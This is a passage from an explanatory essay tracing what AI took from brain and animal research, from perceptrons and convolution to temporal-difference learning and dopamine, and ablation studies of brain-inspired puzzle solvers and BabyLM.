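The 1943 model by McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a self-taught logician, started from the fact that a neuron either sends a pulse or doesn't. They imagined a unit that fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory input is also active. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, the unit fires only if both are active, which is the logical operation "and". With a threshold of 1, it fires if either is active, which is "or". An inhibitory input provides "not". Networks of such units can therefore evaluate any logical statement built from those three operations. In 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann used the same idealised neurons to describe the circuits of a planned computer, the EDVAC, so the model also influenced the design of ordinary computers.

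McCulloch and Pitts assumed that the connections never change, so their networks couldn't learn. The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested in 1949 that a connection between two brain cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps make the other fire. Frank Rosenblatt, also a psychologist, then built a machine whose connections changed with experience. He called it the perceptron and described it in 1958. One version had 400 light sensors, and electric motors turned dials to set the strength of each connection.

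In the usual textbook form, a perceptron changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. If it doesn't fire when it should, it raises the weights of the active inputs, and if it fires when it shouldn't, it lowers them. Suppose two active inputs have weights of 0.2 and 0.3 and the threshold is 1. The weights add up to 0.5, so the perceptron doesn't fire. If it should have fired, a step of 0.5 raises the weights to 0.7 and 0.8. The same inputs then add up to 1.5, and the perceptron fires.

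A single unit of this kind cannot learn to fire only when exactly one of two inputs is active. For the unit to fire for either input alone, each input's weight must reach the threshold. The threshold must be above zero, or the unit would fire with no input. But then the two weights together exceed the threshold, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed this and many other limits of perceptrons in a 1969 book. A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can solve the problem, but Rosenblatt's rule provides no way to adjust the extra layer.

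McCulloch and Pitts started from the fact that a neuron either fires or doesn't, but researchers had to give this up to train networks with several layers. Modern training makes small changes to each weight and relies on the output changing slightly in response. When a unit can only fire or not fire, its output usually stays the same after a small change, then suddenly flips. Engineers therefore replaced the all-or-none pulse with functions whose output varies continuously, keeping only a weighted sum followed by a simple function from the original model of the neuron.

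Artificial neurons leave out most of what a real neuron does. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and needed networks of five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine suggests that the variety of cells in the brain could show engineers how to improve AI. This may be true, but machines have already matched people at chess and in mathematics without copying that variety. The idea of computing with many simple connected units did come from thinking about brains, though Rosenblatt said that perceptrons were not meant as detailed copies of any nervous system.

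### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is the method that trains the extra layers. In a chain of two weights, for example, an input of 1 passes through a first weight of 0.5 and then a second weight of 2, so the output is 1.0. If the right answer is 1.4, the output must rise. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, because the second weight doubles the change. If the second weight were −2, the same adjustment would lower the output. The right correction for an early weight therefore depends on the weights after it. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the network, multiplying by each weight, to find the correction for every weight in one pass.

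Backpropagation came from mathematics. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 as a way to trace how rounding errors build up in a computer's calculations. Paul Werbos later proposed using it on neural networks, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in a 1986 paper. Rumelhart and Hinton had both trained in psychology, but the three wrote that the procedure, in the form they gave it, was not a plausible model of how brains learn.

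The main difficulty with backpropagation in the brain is that the change to each connection would have to depend on the strength of other connections further along the route. Nerve fibres carry pulses in one direction, and nobody has found a return path with matching weights. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the return path doesn't have to match. They sent errors back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually adapted until the random signals became useful. This worked well on small problems, but Sergey Bartunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that it did far worse than ordinary backpropagation on ImageNet. Lillicrap, Hinton and others still think the brain may use differences in neural activity to do something roughly equivalent to backpropagation, which AI researchers took from mathematics.

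### From a cat's visual cortex to ImageNet

The case that AI took a lot from brain research is much stronger in vision. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals patterns of light. Some cells, which they named simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they named complex cells, also responded best to an edge at one angle but kept responding when the edge moved a little. In 1962 they proposed that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

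Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this scheme into a network in 1980. His neocognitron alternated layers of S-cells (for "simple"), which detected features, with layers of C-cells (for "complex"), which still responded when those features shifted slightly. He stacked several pairs of these layers so that later cells responded to combinations of earlier features. The network learned to tell a few handwritten digits apart wherever they appeared.

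The operation that the S-cells perform is close to convolution. On a small scale, imagine an image of four rows and four columns, in which 0 is dark and 1 is bright. A filter covers two rows and two columns at a time. It has a weight of −1 for each square on the left and +1 for each on the right, so it measures how much brighter the right side is. The filter slides across the image, and the network turns negative results into zero. If all four rows of the image are the same, the results are as follows:

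| Each row of the image | What it shows | Filter's output from left to right | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 | Dark to bright in the middle | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 1 | The same edge, one square to the right | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 0 | Bright to dark | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 | No edge | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The individual outputs behave roughly like simple cells, because each responds to one kind of edge in one place. The largest output behaves like a complex cell, since it stays at 2 when the edge moves. Taking the largest value from a group of neighbouring outputs is called max pooling, and many later networks use it.

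In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Fukushima's network had learned its features without labels, whereas backpropagation adjusted every filter in LeCun's to reduce errors on labelled examples. LeCun's network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, because each filter used the same weights at every position. It misread about 5% of the test digits.

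It took another 23 years, and much more data and computation, to persuade most researchers in the field to adopt the design. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network with 60 million weights in the 2012 ImageNet competition. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. The right label was missing from its first five guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Within a few years nearly all research on image recognition used networks of this type.

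Here the idea did come from the brain, and one can trace it from research on cats to the competition. It belonged mainly to Marr's middle level. Fukushima borrowed a rough order of steps and a way of representing an image as features detected in many places and then combined. He didn't need to know how a cat's neurons produce their pulses. LeCun then added backpropagation and the exact sharing of weights, neither of which the visual cortex is known to have. Sharing weights is easy for a computer because it stores a filter once and reuses it, but cells in different parts of the cortex have their own connections, and no known process keeps those connections identical.

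Active neurons in the brain often suppress their neighbours, an effect called lateral inhibition. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also imitated this, adding a step in which strong outputs from some filters weakened the outputs of others at the same position. They reported that it cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tried the same step in a deeper network. It gave no improvement and used extra memory and time, so they left it out, as did most later designers.

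Trained convolutional networks later predicted the activity of real neurons in monkeys. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports that Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University found that the neurons' activity predicts the networks' activity much less accurately.

### Image recognition with less built in

A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby parts of an image belong together and that a feature means the same thing wherever it appears. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a network without most of this built-in structure. They cut each image into squares, typically 16 pixels on a side, and gave the squares to a transformer as if they were the words of a sentence. At that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 squares. The network learned a label for each position, but at the start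 it had no information about which squares were neighbours. Any square could exchange information with any other from the first layer.

This vision transformer did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. With 14 million images the two types performed about equally well, and with a private Google collection of about 300 million the transformer did better. After extra training on ImageNet, the largest version labelled 88.55% of the test photographs correctly, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network, and its training took about a quarter of the computation.

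To check that the amount of data was responsible, the researchers also trained both types of network on random samples of the large collection. The transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network on 9 million images and better on 90 million, as one would expect of an inductive bias. The transformer also learned much of what its designers had left out. Its position labels came to reflect the rows and columns of the image, and some parts of its early layers attended mostly to nearby squares.

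The vision transformer still relied partly on the old assumptions, since it applied the same weights to every square when it first read them in. Its weakness on small collections was also easier to fix than it first seemed. Later in 2020, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a vision transformer on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1% accuracy. They added variety by cropping, distorting and mixing the photographs. This teaches the network that a dog is still a dog elsewhere in the picture, which is close to what convolution assumes. Accuracy improved further when they had the transformer learn from a convolutional network's answers.

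*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), by Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, disputed many researchers' conclusion that convolution, though helpful with little data, is a handicap with a lot. They trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, with computing budgets of 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's specialised chips. Error fell smoothly as the budget grew. After extra training on ImageNet, their best network reached 90.4% accuracy, about the same as the published scores of vision transformers with similar budgets.

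Smith and colleagues compared their results with other people's published figures rather than training both types side by side, so small differences mean little. Together, the two studies suggest that the structure engineers took from the visual cortex helps when data is scarce, is unnecessary when data is plentiful, and does little harm in either case.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning also has roots in biology, though in the study of animal behaviour rather than neurons. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal that came before food. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed that such learning requires more than a signal and an outcome occurring together, contrary to what psychologists had assumed for decades. He taught rats that a noise meant a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the light,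 because they already expected the shock when they heard the noise.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule in which animals learn from surprise. The animal adds up the predictions of all the signals present and compares the total with what happens. If the noise already predicts a shock of strength 1 and a shock of strength 1 arrives, the error is zero and the light gains no value. The engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published mathematically the same rule in 1960, for adjusting an electronic device they named ADALINE, for "adaptive linear neuron".

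Rescorla and Wagner's rule can't explain why a dog that has learned that a tone means food will start to respond to a light that comes before the tone, even when no food follows. Under the rule, the light should not gain value without food. Sutton, who took his first degree in psychology, worked on this problem with Andrew Barto from the late 1970s, long before he wrote "The Bitter Lesson". They proposed that an animal can learn from a change in its own predictions, without waiting for the reward.

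In the temporal-difference rule, V(s) is the total future reward that the learner expects from situation s. When the learner moves from s to the next situation, s′, and receives a reward r, it makes this change:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner now expects and what it expected a moment ago. The learning rate α sets how far one experience changes the prediction, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, the tone has a value of 0.5 and the light starts at 0. When the light comes on and the tone follows without food, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.45. The light's value rises by a tenth of that, to 0.045, even though no food followed it, as in the experiments with dogs.

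The rule also had sources outside psychology. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 had already used its estimate of a later position's value to correct its estimate of an earlier one. Richard Bellman's mathematics of planning in stages, developed in the 1950s, relates the value of one situation to the value of the next in much the same way. But Sutton and Barto used data from animal learning to decide what their rule should do. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the rule to train a backgammon program by having it play itself. A later version lost to a former world champion, Bill Robertie, by one point over 40 games.

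The connection with neurons came later. Wolfram Schultz had been recording from midbrain cells in monkeys. These cells release dopamine, a substance that affects the activity of other neurons. In 1997, he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the cells signal the temporal-difference error. The table compares Schultz's recordings with the rule's predictions for a monkey that sees a light followed by juice worth 1, with γ set to 1 for simplicity.

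| Event | Calculation | Error | Activity of the dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before the monkey has learned anything | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 | A burst |
| Light after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 | A burst |
| Expected juice arrives after learning | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice does not arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | A pause |

The pause is the most striking result because it occurs when nothing happens except that an expected reward fails to appear. Later experiments support the idea that the cells cause learning, which the correlation alone does not prove. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated Kamin's design with rewards and used light to activate rats' dopamine cells when the reward should have been unsurprising. The rats then learned about the second signal after all.

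Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues disputed this account in 2022, arguing that dopamine in mice better fits a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it. If they are right, the match with dopamine is less exact than it once seemed, but AI still took a good learning method from research on behaviour, and the backgammon program plays just as well.

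In the next step, AI clearly influenced neuroscience. Programs using the ordinary rule learn only the average reward to expect. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind had a program learn the possible rewards and the probability of each, and it did better on Atari video games than programs that learned only the average. Dabney and colleagues then asked whether the brain does something similar.

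Researchers reasoned that if dopamine cells differ in how much weight they give to good and bad surprises, the cells as a group could represent a range of outcomes. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A cell that weights good and bad surprises equally settles at a prediction of 5. A cell that gives three times as much weight to good surprises settles at the value V where 3(10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. One that gives three times as much weight to bad surprises settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 would then be below the second cell's prediction and above the other two.

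Dabney and colleagues tested this on existing recordings from mice, made by Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. The mice had received seven different amounts of juice in an unpredictable order. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) reported that the cells differed in how large a reward had to be before their activity rose instead of fell. Each cell's threshold was consistent and related to how strongly the cell reacted to good and bad surprises, as the theory predicts. The researchers used the cells' activity alone to roughly reconstruct the range of rewards that the mice had received.

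Here AI succeeded as a source of ideas about the brain. The Atari scores of DeepMind's method had already shown that it worked, and the research on mice did not improve those scores, although the brain's use of the same method is sometimes cited as proof that DeepMind was on the right track.

### Where "attention" came from

Attention, the central mechanism in transformers, shares its name with a human ability. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2014 for machine translation. Earlier networks compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, which worked poorly for long sentences. Attention gave the network access to all the original words at each step of the translation, with more weight on the most relevant ones. Bahdanau later recalled that he got the idea from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth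 between the two texts, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the project.

The inspiration for attention came from watching oneself translate, which is evidence about behaviour, and owed nothing in particular to recordings of neurons. Attention in a transformer does somewhat resemble attention in the brain. When a person attends to one part of a scene, neurons that respond to that part usually become more active and compete more strongly with the others. The shares of attention that a transformer gives to different words also compete, because they must add up to 1.

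Transformer attention differs from human attention more than it resembles it. People attend selectively because they cannot process everything at once, whereas a transformer compares all the words available to it. In 2014, DeepMind researchers built a network that processed one small part of an image at a time and selected where to look next. That is much closer to human vision, but today's language models don't work that way. Transformer attention may have more in common with memory. In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that its formula matches one step of recall in an updated version of the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of how a group of neurons might retrieve a stored pattern from a fragment. This resemblance was discovered after transformers were already in use.

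### How large is the debt?

In the 2023 paper *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors, among them LeCun, DiCarlo and Marblestone, call neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. Their examples are von Neumann's computer, the convolutional networks that followed from Hubel and Wiesel's work, and reinforcement learning, which they trace to findings about both animal behaviour and neural activity. They infer from this history that AI needs to borrow more from neuroscience, and they call for more investment in research that joins the two fields.

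Convolutional networks are a sound example of AI borrowing from brain research. Reinforcement learning is only partly one, because animal behaviour did guide the temporal-difference rule, but researchers found the rule's famous match with neural activity about a decade later. Transformers are not an example. The 2017 paper that introduced them cites about 40 works, none of which is a study of the brain. Even Fellous and colleagues, who advocate NeuroAI in their workshop report, describe neuroscience and AI as only "loosely inter-connected".

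Dates are a useful check on such claims, because an idea cannot have come from a discovery that nobody had yet made. By this check, experience replay is a more doubtful case. In this method, a program stores its past experiences and goes over them while it learns. Hassabis and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that theories of how memory systems in the mammalian brain interact had directly inspired it.

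| Idea | In brain or animal research | In AI or engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detectors combined in stages | 1962, Hubel and Wiesel | 1980, Fukushima |
| Learning from prediction error | 1972, Rescorla and Wagner | 1960, Widrow and Hoff |
| Temporal-difference error | 1997, dopamine recordings | 1988, Sutton's general account |
| Replay of stored experience | 1994, clear recordings in sleeping rats | 1992, Long-Ji Lin |
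| A range of expected rewards | 2020, Dabney and colleagues | 2017, Bellemare and colleagues |

Lin introduced replay so that robots would not have to repeat experiences that were hard to obtain. Theories of memory older than the 1994 recordings might have influenced him or those who adopted his method, so the dates do not show whether the idea came from brain research. DeepMind's researchers may also have chosen an existing technique partly because they knew of its parallel in the brain. Still, the table supports the sceptics' view that people often noticed a resemblance between AI and the brain only later.

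Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, studied citations between neuroscience and AI papers to get a broader picture than a few chosen cases can give. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he concludes that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He writes that recent achievements in AI "owe neuroscience surprisingly little" in their machinery and operating principles, though he thinks brains still have an efficiency and flexibility that machines lack.

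His finding fits the cases above. Vision researchers took their main idea from Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, and reinforcement learning researchers took guidance from experiments and theories of the 1960s and 1970s. Neither group relied on the modern techniques that let neuroscientists record from thousands of cells or map every connection in a fly's brain. Newer discoveries may be less useful to engineers, or they may just need more time, since 50 years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's paper and the ImageNet result.

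The Transmitter published two commentaries that dispute how to read the analysis. The first, *Citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI*, proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, though it accepts that this is less quantitative. The criticism is fair, because Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's 2012 paper cites LeCun's work but neither Hubel and Wiesel nor Fukushima, so a count of its direct citations would miss the best-documented case of AI borrowing from neuroscience. Rosenblatt, Rumelhart, Hinton and Sutton had all studied psychology, and Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience. Another such person is David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also holds a post at Stanford. For *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, Singer (2026) interviewed him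 about how the two fields have diverged.

Citations can understate how much AI took from brain and animal research, but researchers' biographies can exaggerate it. Hinton trained in psychology, for example, but that does not make backpropagation a discovery about the brain. To show that someone took an idea from brain or animal research, we need to find the idea in that earlier work and evidence that they used it. We have both for Fukushima's S-cells and C-cells.

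The other commentary, *The rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers represents a substantial footprint*, is about what to count. AI research has grown so fast that the share of papers drawing on neuroscience could shrink while their number rises. In a hypothetical case where 50 of 1,000 papers drew on neuroscience one year and 500 of 50,000 did later, the number would have grown tenfold while the share fell from 5% to 1%. The share is a better measure of how much the field as a whole relies on neuroscience, but the number is a better guide to whether the work is worth funding, because one paper like Fukushima's can justify funding many that lead nowhere.

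According to the same commentary, many design choices in current AI tools parallel properties the brain is thought to have. Such parallels are weak evidence that AI borrowed from the brain, since the one between dopamine cells in mice and a program that plays Atari games was found after the program was already working.

A complete record of what AI borrowed from brain and animal research would not show whether AI needed to borrow it. Engineers could have arrived at convolution by noticing that an object stays the same when it moves, and something like this happened in speech recognition. In 1987, Alexander Waibel and colleagues built a network that applied the same weights at each point in a recording, because a speech sound is the same sound whenever it occurs. This reasoning required no facts about the ear or the auditory cortex. However, Hinton was one of those colleagues and knew the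 work on vision, so this is not a clear example of engineers finding the idea independently.

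## Brain-inspired designs tested against plain ones

A machine can use an idea from the brain and work for other reasons, so researchers test the idea by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of the system, training it again and comparing the scores. Simonyan and Zisserman tested lateral inhibition this way.

A high score is weak evidence that the brain-inspired part of a system helped unless the system is also tested without that part, because every such system also contains ordinary parts. Suppose a team starts with a network that scores 60%, adds a module modelled on the brain, trains for longer on more varied examples and reaches 75%. If the original network reaches 74% with the same training, the module contributed one of the 15 points gained.

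For a fair comparison, researchers should give the version without the brain-inspired part as many weights and as much computation as the version with it, and tune it just as thoroughly. They should also train each version several times, because copies of the same network with different random starting weights can get quite different scores.

### Fast and slow modules in a puzzle solver

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that solves puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three features of the brain that inspired the design. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do. The brain has slow rhythms, of 4 to 8 cycles per second, and fast ones, of 30 to 100. Signals also travel back from higher areas to lower ones, which lets the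 brain refine a first impression.

HRM has a slow module, intended for abstract planning, and a fast one for detailed work. Both are small transformers of the same design, and each keeps a list of numbers as its state. The model solves a puzzle as follows:

1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's state, which stays fixed in the meantime.
2. The slow module updates its own state once, using the result.
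3. The model repeats both steps, then reads an answer from the slow module's state.
4. It starts another round from the states it has reached, for up to 16 rounds.

The outer loop repeats whole rounds. During training, the computer corrects the weights after every round. Each round uses a module six times and each module has four layers, so 16 rounds amount to 384 layers of computation, with only eight layers' worth of weights.

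Exact backpropagation through a loop runs back through every repetition. Wang and colleagues consider this biologically implausible, so HRM approximates it by backpropagating through only the last step of each module.

HRM had 27 million weights and about 1,000 training puzzles per task. It scored 40.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first set of Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5%. Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a system's activity varies in. The measure is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction, so equal variation in three directions gives 3. HRM's slow module scored 90 and its fast one 30, a ratio of about 3, compared with 2.25 between higher and lower areas in mice. Before training, the two modules had scored about the same.

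Wang and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. It shows that HRM came to resemble a brain in one respect, but not that the resemblance helped it solve puzzles. They also reported that a plain transformer of the same size scored about half as high as HRM. But that comparison seems to have changed both the modules and the outer loop, so it could not show which of them mattered.

### What the ablations found

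ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the ARC-AGI-1 score impressive for such a small model. A model that had merely fitted the public puzzles might have dropped to 10% or less on the hidden ones.

ARC Prize then replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer came within about five points of HRM without tuning and with less computation, and the two were equal with a single round. The number of rounds in the outer loop mattered much more. A second round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even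 when both used only one round to answer.

The ablation shows that HRM's outer loop works, but engineers did not need the brain to think of it. ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design with a similar loop and a similar rule for deciding when to stop. Mathematicians have also improved rough answers by repetition for centuries, as in Newton's method for finding roots. A defender of HRM could still say that the loop was brain-inspired too, since Wang and colleagues list feedback connections among their inspirations and relate the repeated corrections to brain rhythms.

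Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal went further and removed the biology from the design. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) objects that the biological arguments make it hard to work out why HRM has each of its parts. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which the slow module's state is a draft of the answer and the fast module's state is the rough working. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network for both jobs. It updates the working six times, then the draft once, and runs this cycle three times per round. The two jobs are distinguished by the network's input, which includes the puzzle only when the network is updating the working.

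| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Two, with four layers each | One, with two layers |
| Weights | 27 million | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) |
| Training puzzles per task | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |

The paper won first place among the papers in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It also includes ablations on Sudoku:

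| Version of TRM | Sudoku score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the working and the draft | 82.4% |
| Working split into several states | 77.6% |
| One state for both working and draft | 71.9% |
| HRM's learning shortcut | 56.5% |

The learning shortcut, which Wang and colleagues had defended partly as more plausible for a brain, hurt performance by far the most. The score rose by 31 points when Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced it with backpropagation through a complete cycle.

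### Later tests of the two speeds

Other researchers have confirmed that the separate modules add little. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the layers of the fast one. The resulting model performed about as well as HRM and took 1 hour 48 minutes to run instead of 4 hours 21. Poggio is a neuroscientist who worked with Marr on stereo vision. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of weights. A shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, but separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku, the reverse of Jolicoeur-Martineau's result.

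The modules also don't reliably divide the work as planned. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM holds its developing solution in the slow module for Sudoku but in the fast one for mazes.

The idea of working at several speeds has done better than the modules. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a network with a single state whose numbers change at different rates. After each step, a number s moves towards the network's new output o by the rule s ← (1 − a)s + ao. With a rate a of 1, the number copies the latest output. With a rate of 0.1, a number that starts at 0 and receives an output of 1 every time goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, so it reflects a long run of outputs. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers.

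This version scored 91.2% on the hard Sudoku at the end of training. It scored 81.9% with the same rate for every number and 55.0% with no averaging, so varying the speeds added about nine points. Glass and colleagues think the slow numbers help by preventing the network from memorising its training puzzles. They trace the method to earlier engineering work on networks with several speeds, not to the cortex.

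They also trained TRM twice with a slightly altered recipe. Both copies reached about 88% at their best, but by the end of training one had fallen to 84.6% and the other to 70.0%. Because the score depends so much on when training stops, a five-point gap between one network and two is hard to interpret. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added an extra state, updated less often than the fastest one, to each of three such models. The extra state gave no consistent advantage, but they could do so little training that hardly any version solved a puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show whether the state helps.

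### What "27 million weights" and "1,000 examples" leave out

Much of HRM's appeal came from its small size and small training set, which seemed to show the efficiency of a brain. Both need qualification on the ARC-AGI puzzles. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the test grid and an identification code, but not the puzzle's worked examples. It looks up the code in a table of numbers learned during training. Neri and colleagues count about 449 million numbers in that table, in addition to HRM's 27 million weights. TRM's table is just as large.

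The training data began as 3,988 pairs of grids from 960 puzzles. Rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring them produced about 3.6 million pairs. These variations contain no new rules, so HRM did learn from few puzzles, but it needed far more practice on each one than a person does.

The training data also included the worked examples of the test puzzles. This was not cheating, since the test answers stayed hidden, but the model has to train on a puzzle before it can attempt it. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31%, so most of its success came from those examples and not from general skill acquired elsewhere. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a trained TRM the wrong codes, and its score fell from 40% to zero. The drop is not very surprising, because without the right code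 the model has no information about the rule. They also found that TRM reached 38.25% after the first of its repeated steps, so on these puzzles the later steps add little once training is over.

Large models have surpassed all these scores. A system built on the large model Grok 4 scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, and the best large models now solve nearly all of it. Among small models, the plainer ones have kept improving. Shakhvalieva and colleagues reached 59.5% with a model that had 13.6 million weights and no separate modules. They credit the combination of sending corrections back through only part of the loop, training on large batches of puzzles, and controlling how far the state could change at each step.

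### Learning language from a child's share of words

Alex Warstadt, Ethan Wilcox and other language researchers started the BabyLM challenge in 2023 because language models need so many more words than children do. The annual contest tests ideas about learning from less text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers chose the larger figure as roughly what a child has encountered by about age 13, though at the average of 4.5 million words a year, a child would take 22 years to reach it. Much of the text they supply is transcribed speech, including speech to children, and the rest includes children's books and simple encyclopaedia articles.

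One test uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests measure understanding of short passages, and the organisers have added to them over the years.

| Round | What changed in the rules | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First round | ELC-BERT, a change of architecture, in both text-only categories |
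| 2024 | Entrants could choose their own text; a new category combined text with pictures | GPT-BERT, a change of training objective |
| 2025 | At most ten passes through the text; a new category allowed feedback from a larger model | New objectives and architectures in general |

Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo built both ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT by changing standard language models in ways that did not come from research on children or brains. In an ordinary transformer, each layer works on the accumulated output of the layers below. ELC-BERT learns how much weight each layer should give to each earlier one. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word from the words before it and to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. In "The dog ___ at the postman", only the second method can use "postman" to guess "barked".

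On the organisers' combined score, ELC-BERT beat models trained on trillions of words. It chose the right sentence in about 85% of the grammar pairs, while individual people agree with the expected answer about 89% of the time. A machine can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as much text as a person encounters. However, ELC-BERT went through its text hundreds of times, which no child does, so the organisers later limited the number of passes.

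Many entrants in 2023 tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text, for example from simple speech to encyclopaedia articles, which machine-learning researchers call a curriculum. The organisers concluded that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though some brought modest gains. The entries differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't fully isolate the effect of ordering, but some teams also tested their own models with and without a curriculum. Richard Diehl Martinez and colleagues at Cambridge tried starting with a restricted vocabulary, ordering the text by difficulty, and having the model predict broad classes of word before exact words. None of these consistently beat the same model without a curriculum, but choosing the architecture and training settings carefully helped substantially.

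In 2024, Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank of Stanford tested whether models learn better from speech presented in the order children hear it. They trained models on 29 million words of speech to children, ordered by the child's age or in other ways. Ordering by age made no appreciable difference, but it did matter whether neighbouring sentences came from the same conversation. Speech to children was also no better for training than other text. The researchers took these results as support for the view that children have a better learning algorithm rather than better data.

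That conclusion is plausible, but the experiments show only that language models gain nothing from the order. A child's memory and attention grow during the years of learning, so simple speech may help an immature brain in a way that it can't help a network whose capacity is fixed from the start. Similarly, no entry in the 2024 category with pictures beat the organisers' baseline models, but this shows only that entrants had not found a good way to use pictures. Seeing things may still help with learning words.

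### A simulated visual cortex

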